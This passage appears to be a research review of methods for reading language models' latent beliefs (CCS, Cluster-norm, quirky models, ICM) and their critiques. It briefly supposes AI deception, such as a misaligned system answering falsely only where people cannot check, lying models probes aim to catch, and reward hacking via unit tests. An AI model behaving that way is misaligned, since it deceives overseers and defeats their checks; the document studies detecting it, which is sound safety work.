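Research has since found that models' representation of truth is more complex than a single line from false to true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites across 16 models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which depends on whether the statement contains a negation. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) looks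 for sets of orthogonal directions that all express the same concept of truth, as does any mixture of them with non-negative weights. These results fit Burns's view that many directions can belong to one feature. They also mean that counting directions is a poor way to estimate how many beliefs a model represents.

An argument over Burns's first hypothesis involved the same confusion. A commenter imagined a model that gives each fact its own coordinate, set to 1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. Any direction made of 1s and −1s then treats every statement and its negation as opposites. Three facts allow 2³ = 8 such directions, and a few hundred facts allow more than anyone could check. The commenter thought this exact arrangement unlikely, but expected real models to store facts in groups, such as the claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. Each way of combining the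 groups would give another candidate.

Someone replied that a network cannot have that many features, because its parameter count limits how many it can compute. The commenter answered that a direction can have a low CCS loss without being something the model computes. Both points are sound, and together they are a problem for Burns. His first hypothesis is about the features a model uses, which may be few. His second requires CCS to list those features, but CCS may also return a huge number of directions that the model never uses.

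### Agents that differ on a single point

The critics' deeper objection applies even if researchers count only the features that a model uses. Language models learn to predict text written by people with different beliefs, so inferring who is writing helps them predict it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used a survey of experiments to argue that models do infer and represent the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author. If so, a model may represent what each kind of author takes to be true.

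Robert Huben doubted that the list would be short in a 2022 review of the CCS paper. Burns had discussed three truth-like features, for human opinion, the model's belief and the views of a misaligned AI. Huben expected hundreds, because language models are good at playing roles. A very capable model might represent how the world looks to a superhumanly well-informed anarcho-syndicalist, an equally well-informed liberal, and so on. These views would overlap in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest, but wanted to see an experiment. He also pointed out that Burns and colleagues had scored CCS against the right answers, which measures a model's knowledge only if the model knows all of them.

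Picking one candidate from several hundred would take fewer than the ten bits of information that Burns was prepared to accept. The length of the list therefore matters less than whether anything could provide that information. The DeepMind researchers had a stronger argument on this second point. They expected the models behind very capable agents to simulate other agents, including superhuman ones, and to represent those agents' knowledge much as they represent their own. A misaligned system would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might also model an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong about one thing, because considering what would follow if it were wrong is a useful way to reason.

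Neither of Burns's methods excludes such an agent. It knows as much as the model about everything else, so it is just as confident on questions that people can't answer, and it isn't lying when it is wrong. Stricter logical rules don't exclude it either, because its beliefs can be perfectly coherent.

Labels help only if they cover a statement on which the candidates disagree. Suppose a model and its simulated twin agree on 999 statements and disagree only on whether a diamond is still in its vault. Researchers can't tell them apart by checking the other 999. They would need the answer about the diamond, which is what they were trying to find out. The DeepMind researchers added that the problem also affects people who only want true predictions and do not care what the model itself believes, because the candidates may disagree about those predictions.

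Burns could reasonably reply that his first hypothesis is about features a model represents consistently, whatever the prompt. If a model represents its mistaken twin only occasionally, a search over many prompts would miss the twin and find the model's own belief. But Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind saw a risk that the model's own knowledge might also appear only under certain prompts. They therefore expected even improved methods to produce false positives of this kind, although their experiments with a character's opinion gave only limited evidence of this.

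The commenter who counted directions proposed a way to avoid choosing among the candidates. Researchers would search for any coherent and reasonably salient feature that classifies a plan differently from plans known to be good, and reject the plan if they found one. If the search succeeds, this would catch every plan the model considers bad, without researchers having to identify which feature is the model's belief. But it would also reject any good plan that some simulated person disapproves of, and with hundreds of simulated people, that might be most plans.

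### Is there a belief to find?

Some critics think the list may not include the model's own belief. One reader of the DeepMind results argued that a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant, contains nothing but simulations of people, so it has no secret knowledge of its own for a probe to detect. The closest thing would be a kind of average human opinion, which the model computes before adjusting for whoever is supposed to be writing. That reader would look for it about halfway through the network. Training a model to behave as a consistent assistant might create something more like a belief.

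Chinchilla, GPT-J and most of the other models in the early experiments had no such training. If the reader is right, those experiments could not have found a model's own belief, however good the method was. They would then be weaker evidence against CCS on later models, but the early successes would no longer be evidence for it either. Burns suspected something similar about the models of 2022.

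The argument's step from how a model was trained to what it contains is a little too quick. Representing events themselves, and not only each person's view of them, could help a model predict what many different people will write about those events. Experiments can test whether a model does this.

### What experiments have measured since

An early test used short stories in which a character misses an important event. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave such stories to Mistral-7B, a small instruction-tuned model. They followed each story with a statement, such as one about what the jug contains, and used labels to train linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

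Many heads revealed what was true in the story. Most revealed Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers did so with over 80 per cent accuracy, and some heads held both kinds of information. The model also appears to use these representations. When the researchers shifted activations along a direction for "true for the character, false in reality", its accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 per cent. So even a small model can represent somebody's mistaken belief alongside the facts, as the critics expected. But the facts were much easier to find, which gives some support to Huben's suggestion of a stronger signal.

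The results change when the model plays a character itself instead of telling a story about one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used labelled questions to find a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They then replayed conversations in which the model claims to be conscious, or describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On questions related to the conversation, the direction reversed, so that false answers looked factual and vice versa. General science questions were mostly unaffected. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

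The researchers also tried CCS. It usually beat chance with no preceding conversation, but usually did worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation. It was not reliably accurate even on the general questions. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so it may be a bigger problem for more capable models. A story that was plainly fiction had much less effect than a conversation in which the model played a part.

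This seems to count against a stable belief, but Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much more stability in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They made Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested it on false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They scored the claims on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. A direction that separated falsehoods the character would accept from those the character would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. At least for these roles, what the character believes and what is true are separate features in the model, as Burns's plan requires.

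Training can change whatever these probes measure, and deeper training had more effect. A method designed to instil a character raised the claims by 0.12. Training on bad medical advice, which is known to make models behave badly in general, raised false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, leaving a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original.

The choice of training examples may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They defined a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as an assistant with no reason to lie. They then tested whether the outputs of linear probes matched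 the default belief or the character's.

The scores below are AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B. Each is the probability that a probe ranks a random answer that fits the default belief above a random answer that contradicts it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the middle column, each answer follows the instructions that produced it, so a probe can succeed by detecting only the instructions. In the last column, both answers follow the instruction to play the character.

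| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instructions |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

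Two of these probes dropped below chance when the instructions no longer revealed the answer. In further tests, von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes partly detected whether an answer obeyed instructions or was likely to come next. The last row shows their own probe. Its training data included questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer, so the answer that obeyed instructions was false. This probe could still identify the model's default belief while the model was role-playing as someone else.

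This is the best evidence so far that a model's usual view survives when it plays a role, and that a linear probe can find it. It supports Burns's third hypothesis more than his fourth, because the researchers needed labels and had to identify which other features to rule out. None of the eight existing probes they tested was a CCS probe. The researchers also expect more confounders remain. On Gemma 4, a newer Google model, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests for known confounders but scored only 0.171 with the characters.

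The study also kept only questions the assistant answered correctly, so the default belief always matched what informed people think. A probe for human expert opinion would have earned the same scores. To tell the two apart, researchers would need questions on which the model and the experts differ, as in Burns's first method for choosing. The characters were also easy to distinguish from the assistant, since each disagreed with it on about 100 questions. A simulated agent that disagreed on only one would be far harder to detect, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested looking for a structural difference between how a network represents truth and how it represents other features. If a model stores its own knowledge and simulated knowledge in the same way, no test of the answers alone will separate them.

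## Can the probing method be repaired?

CCS fails for several reasons, some of which look fixable. A distractor can split the data into groups unrelated to the right answer. Training can produce a poor probe because of its initialization. And in most experiments, researchers can't be certain what knowledge the model contains, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the model lacked the knowledge. Separate research groups have worked on each of these problems.

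### Normalising each group of questions separately

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove distractors before training starts. Burns and colleagues had normalised the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts across the whole dataset. Cluster-norm normalises them within groups of similar questions:

1. Run both texts of each contrast pair through the model and record the activations at the last token, as in CCS.
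2. Average the two lists of activations in each pair.
3. Sort the pairs into groups with similar averages, using a clustering algorithm that decides for itself how many groups there are.
4. Within each group, subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text and rescale, and do the same for the "No" texts. Then train CCS or PCA on the result.

Averaging each pair is meant to protect the information about truth. One text in each pair is true and the other is false, so averaging cancels that difference but keeps anything the two texts share, such as a stray "Banana" at the end. The groups should therefore differ in the distractor rather than in truth.

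In the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", the probe could detect the extra word through its XOR with the attached answer. If the clustering puts all the "Banana" reviews in one group, the XOR is 1 for every text in that group that calls its review positive. The average over those texts is therefore also 1, and subtracting it leaves zero. About half of the same texts are true, so truth averages about 0.5, and subtracting that leaves +0.5 for the true texts and −0.5 for the false ones.

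Rohin Shah had warned that a stricter normalisation could remove truth along with the distractor, and Cluster-norm carries that risk. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so the review's sentiment remains in the pair's average. If Cluster-norm grouped the pairs by sentiment, every "positive" text in the group of positive reviews would be true, and subtracting the group's average would erase the truth completely. The method depends on the pair averages containing little information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues wrote that this seems to hold in practice but may need more study.

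Cluster-norm also keeps any direction that combines the extra word with truth. A probe along such a direction would classify every "Banana" review correctly and every "Shed" review incorrectly, with a perfect CCS loss.

The main tests used Mistral-7B. The researchers applied Cluster-norm only to the training questions and normalised the test questions in the ordinary way, because a useful probe should also work on questions outside the training groups. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

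| Test | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-norm | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random extra word | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| True or false claims, plain prompt | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| True or false claims, "literal" prompt | CCS | 73 | 74 | 81 |

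When the distractor was a random extra word, Cluster-norm closed well over half of the accuracy gap between the label-free methods and a labelled probe. It usually helped on five other models too. Its advantage was smaller when the distractor was Alice's opinion, and on one model, Phi-2, it made the probes worse. The original problem was also milder than Farquhar and colleagues had found. On Mistral-7B, only a few of the ordinary CCS probes tracked Alice's opinion, although most of the others were no better than chance.

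When the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, through the story about avoiding the word "Company", Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the failure. Most CCS probes identified the topic accurately with either normalisation, so the test provided no evidence about Cluster-norm. In CCS's favour, Mistral-7B's own accuracy on company texts fell from 96 to 39 per cent under the misleading prompt, while PCA on its activations classified all of them correctly. The researchers suspected that a model of this size does not represent Alice's implied view as clearly as Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters. If they are right, the distractor would return in larger models.

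### Why simulated knowledge survives

Cluster-norm can remove Alice's stated opinion because the sentence giving it appears in both texts of a pair, so the opinion shows up in the pair's average and can separate the pairs into groups. But a model may also represent some character's judgement of whether the attached answer is right. That judgement switches between "Yes" and "No" just as the model's own judgement does. Both cancel in the average, so the clustering cannot detect them and the normalisation leaves them in place. Removing one and keeping the other would require some way to tell them apart.

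Laurito and colleagues did not claim to have such a sign, and they ran the last test in the table to show the limit of their method. They asked about common claims using versions of the plain, literal and professor prompts from the DeepMind experiments. CCS scored 66, 73 and 76 per cent with ordinary normalisation, and Cluster-norm changed none of these scores by more than a percentage point. There was no distractor to remove, and they thought the prompt had changed the quality of the knowledge itself.

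So Cluster-norm addresses the objection about crude distractors, at least those that split the data cleanly, but not the objection about truth-like features. Canavan and colleagues later tested it on more realistic distractors in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

### Replacing the loss with an equation

Schouten and Bloem worked on the loss itself. They considered the confidence term a crude way to keep the probe away from directions in which the activations hardly vary, because it favours salient directions even when the right one is less salient. They argued that the probe should look for relative contrast consistency, which means that the two texts lie on opposite sides of the origin to a degree that is large compared with how much the activations vary in that direction anyway.

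Their method needs only standard linear algebra. Let each row of D be the difference between the normalised "Yes" and "No" activations of one pair, and let X hold all the activations, "Yes" and "No" together. They look for directions t that satisfy

(DᵀD − XᵀX) t = μ t

A direction that solves an equation of this form is called an eigenvector, and the number μ is its eigenvalue. If x and y are the positions of a pair's two texts along t, and t has length one, then adding up over all the pairs gives

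μ = Σ(x − y)² − Σ(x² + y²) = −2Σxy

The new method keeps only the part of PCA's objective that measures consistency. The eigenvalue is large when x and y tend to have opposite signs. A pair at 2 and −2 contributes 16 − 8 = 8, and a pair at 7 and 3 contributes 16 − 58 = −42. PCA gives both pairs a score of 16.

This version still has some preference for salient directions, since a pair at 4 and −4 contributes 32, four times as much as a pair at 2 and −2. Schouten and Bloem also tried a version that divides where the first one subtracts:

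μ = Σ(x − y)² / Σ(x² + y²)

Here every perfectly opposed pair scores 2, no matter how far it is from the origin, while the pair at 7 and 3 scores 16/58, or about 0.28.

Either equation has an exact solution, so there is no training and no random start. The same activations always produce the same directions. The sign of each direction is still undetermined, as it is with CCS.

These are the results, in per cent, on Llama-2-7b for some of the nine datasets. The CCS figures come from 30 random starts, and "position" is the token at which the researchers read the activations.

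| Dataset | Position | CCS: lowest, median, highest | PCA | Subtracting version | Dividing version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Answer | 86, 87, 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Amazon reviews | Full stop | 92, 93, 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank | Full stop | 48, 93, 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | Answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA | Answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE | Answer | 46, 50, 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

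The equations matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable. Where CCS depended on its random start, their accuracy mostly fell between that of its worst and best runs. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a typical CCS run was more accurate than both equations. The reformulation therefore removes the risk of an unlucky start but does not make the method more accurate. It also strengthens the case that CCS optimizes for relative consistency, since a method that optimizes for nothing else produces nearly the same probes.

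### What the eigenvalues show

An eigenvalue problem produces a list of directions, ranked by how consistently they separate the pairs. If the contrast pairs differ in only one respect, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the others. This was true on Amazon reviews, but on SNLI the eigenvalues declined gradually, and they were generally more spread out on datasets where CCS was unreliable. The user can therefore tell from the eigenvalues, without any labels, when the pairs may differ in more than one feature.

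One example is COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects in which the model chooses the more plausible of two options. Every method did badly on it. Two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples that the top direction separated most strongly and found that it divided unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones and had little to do with plausibility. In one question, a host serves dinner to guests, and the options are that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The second direction identified the plausible option 70 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 30 CCS probes.

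Nobody planted this distractor, which appears in a public dataset from 2011. It supports the critics' suspicion that real data contains such patterns, and shows that a researcher can sometimes catch one. But someone had to look at the examples and recognise sentiment, and the researchers needed labels to learn that the second direction was better. PCA would have worked almost as well here, because its second direction scored 71 per cent. On questions that people cannot evaluate, a user might see two strong directions and not know what either one means.

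A single dominant eigenvalue shows only that the pairs differ consistently in one main way. That difference could be truth, but it could equally be agreement with a simulated expert.

The ranking also depends on how the pairs are built, so the first direction does not always track truth. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of statements about cities, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and used all six possible pairs. The first direction separated true from false, the second showed whether the statement would be true without its "not", and the third showed whether it contained "not". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports a different order for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, using only pairs of true and false statements, some plain and some negated. There the first direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a direction that reverses its meaning when a statement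 contains "not", but only 0.16 with the general truth direction.

### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Better normalisation and a better loss still leave the problem of judging a probe when nobody knows what the model believes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues addressed this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by training models to know the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. The model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "25 + 14 = 49" true. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on twelve such tasks each.

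Their main test imitates the problem that the Alignment Research Center described. They trained each probe on Alice's easiest questions, which stand for the ones people can check, and tested it on Bob's hardest, where the model's output is wrong and no one could correct it. They scored the probes by the share of a gap that each one recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

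All three quantities are AUROC values measured against the correct answers. The floor, 0.53 on average, is the score of a probe that learns Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on prompts that mention Alice.

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe (logistic regression) on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
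| Labelled difference between averages on contrast pairs | 72% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The first column is encouraging for probing in general. Probes could still read the right answers while the model was giving Bob's, and even the label-free methods recovered more than half of the gap, though labels helped considerably.

Burns had suggested training CCS directly on the hard questions. When Mallen and colleagues did this, adding all of Alice's and Bob's questions to the training data, CCS lost most of its accuracy (second column). They concluded that the label-free methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". A likely reason is that the larger training set contains more features the probe can learn instead of truth, including the name in the prompt and Bob's own consistent set of answers.

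CCS and PCA did have one advantage. They rarely switched to tracking the model's output when Bob appeared, and a probe that worked well on Alice's easy questions usually worked well on Bob's hard ones too. Labelled probes were less predictable, particularly in later layers, where they sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output. The researchers thought the ideal might be a labelled method that was similarly insensitive to who is speaking.

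The result also depended on wording. When Mallen and colleagues replaced the single question format with a mixture of at least ten formats on Mistral-7B, the share recovered by CCS fell from 67 per cent to slightly below zero. PCA's share fell from 59 per cent to 6, while that of the labelled probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83. Ending every prompt with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", reversed most of these losses. With that ending, PCA trained on all the questions recovered 67 per cent, so more unlabelled data does not always worsen the result.

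### Does this test the critics' objection?

The experiment with Alice and Bob partly tests whether a probe can distinguish the truth from truth-like features. Bob's answers are such a feature, since he has a definite view on every question and his views differ from the facts. A probe could have learned "what the person in the prompt would say", which matches the truth as long as that person is Alice. Probes from the middle layers mostly learned something else, which stayed accurate when Bob replaced Alice. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a model represents only the beliefs of whoever is speaking.

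But the main test helps the probe a great deal, because it trains the probe only on prompts where the model is truthful and uses correct labels to decide which side of the probe means "true". The critics asked whether a search without labels could identify the model's belief when the data contain several consistent sets of beliefs. Training on all the questions comes closest to testing that. In that test, CCS recovered 15 per cent of the gap, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose its sign.

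Quirky models are also easier cases than the ones that worried Farquhar and colleagues. There are two characters, the prompt names the speaker, and Bob's errors follow a simple rule. Mallen and colleagues thought it implausible that a model keeps every possible character's knowledge available in every context, so the finding may not extend to models that imitate thousands of people. They also noted that their models leave out the case where a model might always answer as the human simulator does, departing from the truth only where people can't check, with no name in the prompt to signal it.

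### Label-free probing since 2025

More recent work has mostly used label-free steps for narrower purposes. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) used CCS unchanged as a measuring instrument. It gave 16 models matched pairs of harmful and safe statements, many differing only by the word "not", and checked whether the probe's outputs reversed when the meaning did. On the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the paper's two consistency scores by 0.27 and 0.32, while rephrasing the statements changed them by 0.03 and 0.07. So the probes were responding to negation, but it is less clear that they were detecting beliefs, because they could have been picking up a statement's offensiveness, which is also a salient feature. The comparison also included only models on which the probes already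 separated harmful from safe statements fairly well, and identifying those models requires labels.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as label-free. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, notes that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* distinguishes the steps at which supervision enters. Its method finds the strongest direction among the differences between true and false statements, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Swapping which statement counts as true does not change that direction, so the calculation uses no labels. But someone had to know which statement was true to write each pair, a requirement CCS avoids by attaching "Yes" and "No" to a question.

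In the same work, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.94 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, close to a labelled probe's 0.99. On a mixture of two harder datasets, its AUROC fell to 0.64, while the labelled probe still reached 0.84. The direction for truth seems to vary with the kind of fact, so any single direction would be a compromise between the directions for different kinds.

Probes trained on labels can also do poorly on unfamiliar tasks. *Circe* (2026) tests ways of telling whether Llama-3-8B's own answers to four sets of questions were right. It compares three label-free scores, computed from the model's internal states, with two classifiers that other researchers had trained on labelled data. The classifiers had AUROC values between 0.46 and 0.58, while all three label-free methods stayed above 0.55 on every set. This supports Burns's worry that what a probe learns from labels may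 not carry over to new tasks. The comparison is limited, though, because the classifiers were trained on different data and 0.55 is itself a low score.

The most promising recent repair combines the two approaches. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a probe trained with labels to detect whether a model considers an answer correct. When they changed the question from "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.65. They then showed models the same inputs under different instructions and recorded how the activations changed. Because the inputs stayed the same, they attributed the changes to the way the model had to express its answer. Most of the change lay in about eight directions. Removing these directions from the probe required no labels and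 raised its AUROC on the negated question to 0.80. On judgements about whether a response is safe, the same step raised AUROC under negation from 0.48 to 0.89.

Like Cluster-norm, this works by removing something known to be irrelevant. Here the researchers could produce the irrelevant variation themselves by rewording the instruction, but they cannot do that for a distractor they have not thought of. The probe also needs labels to train on. Jang and colleagues showed that it can learn from the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers instead of correct labels, and that it then keeps tracking those answers when a negated question makes the model contradict itself. The probe thus recovers a judgement that the model expresses properly under ordinary questioning. If the model answered the ordinary question falsely, the probe would learn the false answer.

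## Did label-free methods without probes revive the idea?

In June 2025, a team that included Burns introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM takes a list of claims and searches for True and False labels that the model can predict from one another and that break no logical rule. It doesn't use the model's activations. Researchers then show the labeled claims to the model as examples, or fine-tune the model on them. On two of the three main benchmarks, the result came within about a point of training on correct labels.

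### How ICM scores a set of labels

The experiments used base models. Each claim ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model continues with "True" or "False". To score one label, ICM hides it, shows the model every other claim with its label, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Repeating this for every label and adding up the logarithms gives the mutual predictability of the set:

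P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is one claim and yᵢ is its label. The full score subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α, which the researchers first set to 50, controls the balance. Someone has to write the contradiction rules for each task, but they are simple. For example, two solutions to a maths problem cannot both be right if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

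The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks on code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four labellings remain.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Contradictions | Mutual predictability |
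|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | None | High |
| True, False, True, False | None | Lower, because it reverses the meaning of "harmless" |
| False, True, True, False | None | Low, because the two pairs follow opposite ideas |
| True, False, False, True | None | Low, for the same reason |

Negation consistency cannot distinguish these labellings because it scores each pair separately. Mutual predictability links the pairs, so if honesty is labelled more harmless than lying, the model should assign a higher probability to correct code being labelled more harmless than hacking. The model has also learned what "harmless" and "True" mean, which favours the first labelling over its mirror image, whereas CCS had no such information to determine its sign.

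This scoring method answers the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues. If the labels came from coin tosses, the model could not predict one from the others. It would give each label a probability of about 0.5, and a set of 1,000 labels would score 1,000 × ln 0.5 = −693. If the model gave each correct label a probability of 0.9, the set would score 1,000 × ln 0.9 = −105.

But a truth-like feature can still score higher than truth. Suppose the model can predict each label with a probability of 0.92 when the labels follow common opinion. Those labels score −83, so ICM would choose them over the correct ones. The paper presents mutual predictability as the solution to the problem that other prominent features also satisfy logical rules. Mutual predictability excludes arbitrary features, but any concept that the model can predict more easily than truth will still score higher.

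### The search

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to check, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the others.
4. If that label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
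5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Suppose the set contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both labelled True, when the search picks "5 + 5 = 10". The model labels this True as well, which contradicts the first claim. ICM can keep the old mistake and mark the new claim False, or change the old label to False. To score each option, ICM hides each label in turn and has the model predict it from the others. Say the model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 under the first option, so their logarithms add up to −4.6. If it gives each label 0.9 under the second, the total is −0.3. ICM chooses the second option because its total is higher, and so corrects one of its own random mistakes.

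The last step lets the search leave a poor labelling even when every small change makes the score worse at first. T starts at 10, which gives the search a 61 per cent chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5. After a thousand steps, that chance is about 2 per cent. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell only moderately.

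The researchers found that many contradictions remained without step 4, even though the score already penalises them. With α at 50, the penalty is so small that raising one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.94 offsets a contradictory pair.

### Results against correct labels and crowd workers

The three main tasks were to judge solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K verification), to judge answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). A fourth asked which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the rest. These are the percentages of correct answers on test questions, as the revised version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports them:

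| Task | Dataset's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Better response | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

Without any examples, the same base models scored 48 per cent on maths, 60 on misconceptions and 50 on the choice of responses. ICM also did better than training on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model trained with a lot of human feedback.

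ICM beat people only on Alpaca. One crowd worker labeled each comparison in the training data, while the researchers used the majority vote of four people as the correct answer in the test. A method that predicts what most people prefer can therefore beat a single noisy annotator without revealing anything people don't already know.

The answers for the blog posts, by contrast, came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves. Five annotators labelled 100 test pairs with an estimated accuracy of 60 per cent. ICM reached 80 per cent, so it drew out an ability these annotators lacked.

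The model also learned more from ICM's labels than from a set of correct labels in which the researchers had flipped some at random to match ICM's accuracy. The researchers suspected that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better, so even the mistakes in them follow some pattern.

### Training an assistant

Developers usually train a chat assistant by asking people to compare pairs of responses and training a reward model to predict their choices. The assistant then learns, by reinforcement learning, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In the 2025 experiment, the ICM team tried to replace the human judgments with labels from ICM. ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons from the data used in training Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A first reward model, trained on these labels, then labelled the rest of the nearly 400,000 comparisons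 in the set.

The final reward model scored 75.0 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 72.2 per cent for a reward model trained on human labels. The assistant trained with the final reward model won 60 per cent of comparisons against the assistant trained with the human-supervised model. Neither assistant was close to the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training and won 92 per cent of comparisons against the human-supervised assistant.

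In the revised paper, the team repeated the experiment on Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, with 5,000 comparisons. The long conversations would not all fit into one prompt, so the team split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part and had it relabel the remaining part. This time the two assistants did equally well on average. The unsupervised one did better on chat and safety, and the human-supervised one did better on maths and coding.

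The results for the reward models were less favourable. With 5,000 comparisons, ICM slightly outperformed human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse on average on Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the reward models were close to chance on two difficult test sets, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66 per cent. The researchers still expect label-free training to do better once models broadly surpass people at the task. Their results so far point the other way, since human labels did relatively better with the stronger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

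### What ICM cannot find

The team also designed a task that ICM should fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and the team labeled that poem as better. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

Nobody could reasonably expect a label-free method to guess such a preference, but the experiment shows that ICM, like CCS, works only when the desired concept is salient to the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues add that people must still describe the task, because the method gives them only limited control over how the model behaves.

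### Simpler methods on the same data

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM produce its accuracy. Their methods drop the explicit search for mutually predictable labels and keep one or two other ingredients:

- Random examples: show the model a few claims with random labels before each question.
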